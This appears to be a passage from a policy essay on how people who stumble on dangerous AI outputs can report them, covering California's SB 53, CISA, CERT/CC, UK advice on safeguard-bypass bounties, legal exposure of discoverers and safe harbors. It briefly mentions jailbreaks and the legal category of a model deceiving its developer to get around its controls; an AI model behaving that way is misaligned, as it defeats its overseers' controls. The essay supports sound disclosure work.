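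Most accidental finds would not qualify as incidents under the law. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model that, outside a test, deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A chatbot that gives a stranger usable instructions for a weapon meets none of these conditions if nobody has used the instructions. The law also excludes risks from information available in similar form elsewhere. GAO noted that none of the information behind its chatbots' attack plans was new, so the law might exclude those plans for that reason too.

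The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the law's whistleblower protections as covering developers' employees, so a customer who reports a problem does not get them. An amateur loses little by using the portal, especially after someone has been hurt, but should also report the problem elsewhere.

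Another part of SB 53 may be more useful to amateurs. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the company. The law does not require a reply, though, so an inbox that sends only automated responses might well comply.

The law may change. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not specify whether the expansion would cover a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California makes as it puts the law into practice. A duty to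 acknowledge public reports would cost the state little. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report.

Federal options are weaker. In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no clear federal office for voluntary reports about AI capabilities. At the time, an executive order required companies to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2026, the Carnegie report described the federal government as still working through such questions.

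The remaining options are general security channels. CISA's form is for organisations that have had a cybersecurity incident, so it is a poor choice for someone reporting an alarming chat. CERT/CC, which got David Kuszmar's report to OpenAI, accepts anonymous reports about any company's system. Because it handles vulnerabilities, it is a better place to report a failed safeguard than a new capability that no policy forbids.

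British officials have published advice but have not offered the public an inbox for these reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a post by staff of the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, who welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched. The staff advised developers to define what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make each report easy to track, for example with a unique number. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. With a tracking number, Barton-Cooper would have known whether xAI had registered his message.

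### Where the law can catch a discoverer

The most common legal risk is breaching the company's terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Someone who gets a harmful answer by accident has rarely been probing, but repeating the prompt to see whether it works again is probing. Longpre and Appel add that terms may forbid "automatic data collection", so someone who writes a script to ask the same question 50 times may break a second rule. The likely penalty is losing the account, which a company can impose without going to court.

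Criminal laws on computer misuse pose less risk to someone who only types questions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main American anti-hacking law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who use their permitted access for an improper purpose. The risk rises when a discovery gives the finder access to other people's data, as happened when Sammy Azdoufal's app connected to thousands of vacuums. It also rises when an AI agent acts for someone, because the agent may enter a system the user never meant to access.

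Some model output may be legally risky just to possess. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a person who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, though they add that the use of AI may raise new legal questions. Under the Atomic Energy Act, acquiring such secrets is a crime only if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, which an accidental discoverer would not. But the Espionage Act also covers unauthorised people who wilfully keep defence secrets instead of handing them to an official entitled to receive them.

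The user might not be protected even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. *The Progressive* prepared an article on the hydrogen bomb from such sources, and in 1979 the government still got a court to block it for several months before dropping the case. An amateur can rarely tell whether a weapon design is genuine, and the officials who could tell are unlikely to confirm it. Saving the conversation is normally good advice, but it is therefore less safe here. Someone who suspects that a reply contains nuclear secrets would do better to stop, tell the developer the date and general subject without quoting the reply, and ask a lawyer what to do with the rest. FLARE-AI's opening questions would not catch this problem because they screen out only child sexual abuse material.

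If the material is child sexual abuse imagery, the discoverer's motives may be no defence. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting evidence of it can be illegal, whether it is real or synthetic. Only one of the 12 systems they surveyed, the AI Incident Database, gave senders any guidance. FLARE-AI blocks such reports at the first step and directs people to the proper authorities. During the consultation, child-safety organisations named the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Nobody should take screenshots or forward the files. Because FLARE-AI blocks the whole report, the developer may never learn of the failure unless the discoverer separately tells it, in words alone, which model produced the material.

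Some countries also restrict what text people may possess. In Britain it is an offence to hold, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Someone who saved a chatbot's bomb instructions in order to report them would have a good argument that they had such an excuse, but the argument would be much weaker if they had kept the instructions for a year rather than a day.

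Checking whether instructions work can also be a crime. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of making a controlled substance to test a model's design for it.

### What a safe harbor covers

A safe harbor can remove only the risks that the company controls. Longpre and Appel ask companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that the researchers broke the company's testing rules. That promise would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. No company's promise can bind a prosecutor or a rival company whose chatbot gave the same reply, or make it legal to keep illegal images.

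Existing safe harbor promises may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that when a security programme excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether its protections still apply. Someone might reasonably assume that a published safe harbor covers every honest report, then discover that it covers only the kinds of flaw listed on the same page.

Safe harbors are also poorly suited to accidental discoverers because they set rules for testing, and these people were not testing and had probably never read the rules. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law, but its policy is similarly limited to access solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw.

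Someone who finds a dangerous capability by accident usually needs little legal protection for the original conversation, because they asked an ordinary question. The legal risk begins when they repeat the prompt to confirm the result or try it on a second chatbot, because they are then probing the system without having agreed to anyone's rules for testing.

Companies could fix most of this by promising in their policies not to sue or ban people over a dangerous reply that they received in ordinary use and reported promptly. The promise could allow one repeat to confirm the reply. It could cover only the exchanges in the report, so that a malicious user couldn't report one reply to protect an account that had collected hundreds.

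### Theft, overload and liability

A central store of unpatched jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would be a more attractive target because it might also host shared collections of jailbreaks for training filters.

Reports can still leak without a central store, because each recipient has a copy. Suppose a sender gives the full report to 12 organisations, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. A single clearinghouse with the same 2% chance would be much less likely to leak that report, but a break-in could expose all its reports at once. Senders can reduce both risks by giving most recipients a short description and only the developer a way to find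 the full conversation.

Easier reporting would also bring more false reports. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can now take a day or more. That effort discourages useful reports, but it also limits how far a mistaken one can spread. Allan Brooks had to find and contact each agency himself. With automatic delivery, he could have sent his warning about an imaginary threat to dozens of organisations in an afternoon.

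Sorting reports before forwarding them would prevent much of this waste. If 12 organisations each spend an hour on a false report, they spend 12 hours in total, whereas a clearinghouse could reject it in one. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw and asks better questions than most forms, but it doesn't employ anyone to judge the answers. Researchers who tested it also worried about large numbers of near-identical reports and suggested software to group those with similar meanings. If a clearinghouse rejected a true report, none of the 12 organisations would see it, so people would still need to be able to write to the developer directly.

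Companies may also overload reporting channels. O'Brien and colleagues fear that vague definitions would lead developers to report too much to avoid liability. They cite the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives.

Liability may also have the opposite effect, leading companies to leave reports unanswered so that there is less of a record to use against them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after public criticism. This suggests that companies think about such lawsuits, but it is only indirect evidence about why reports go unanswered.

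A company that ignores reports can less easily claim it didn't know about them if a third party keeps a dated record of notifying it. That record might also lead a cautious legal department to advise against joining. Governments could make participation safer by keeping the reports confidential, as California does by exempting critical safety incident reports from its public records law. They could also make refusing to join riskier by letting courts treat a notice sent to a company's published address as received, even if nobody there opened it.
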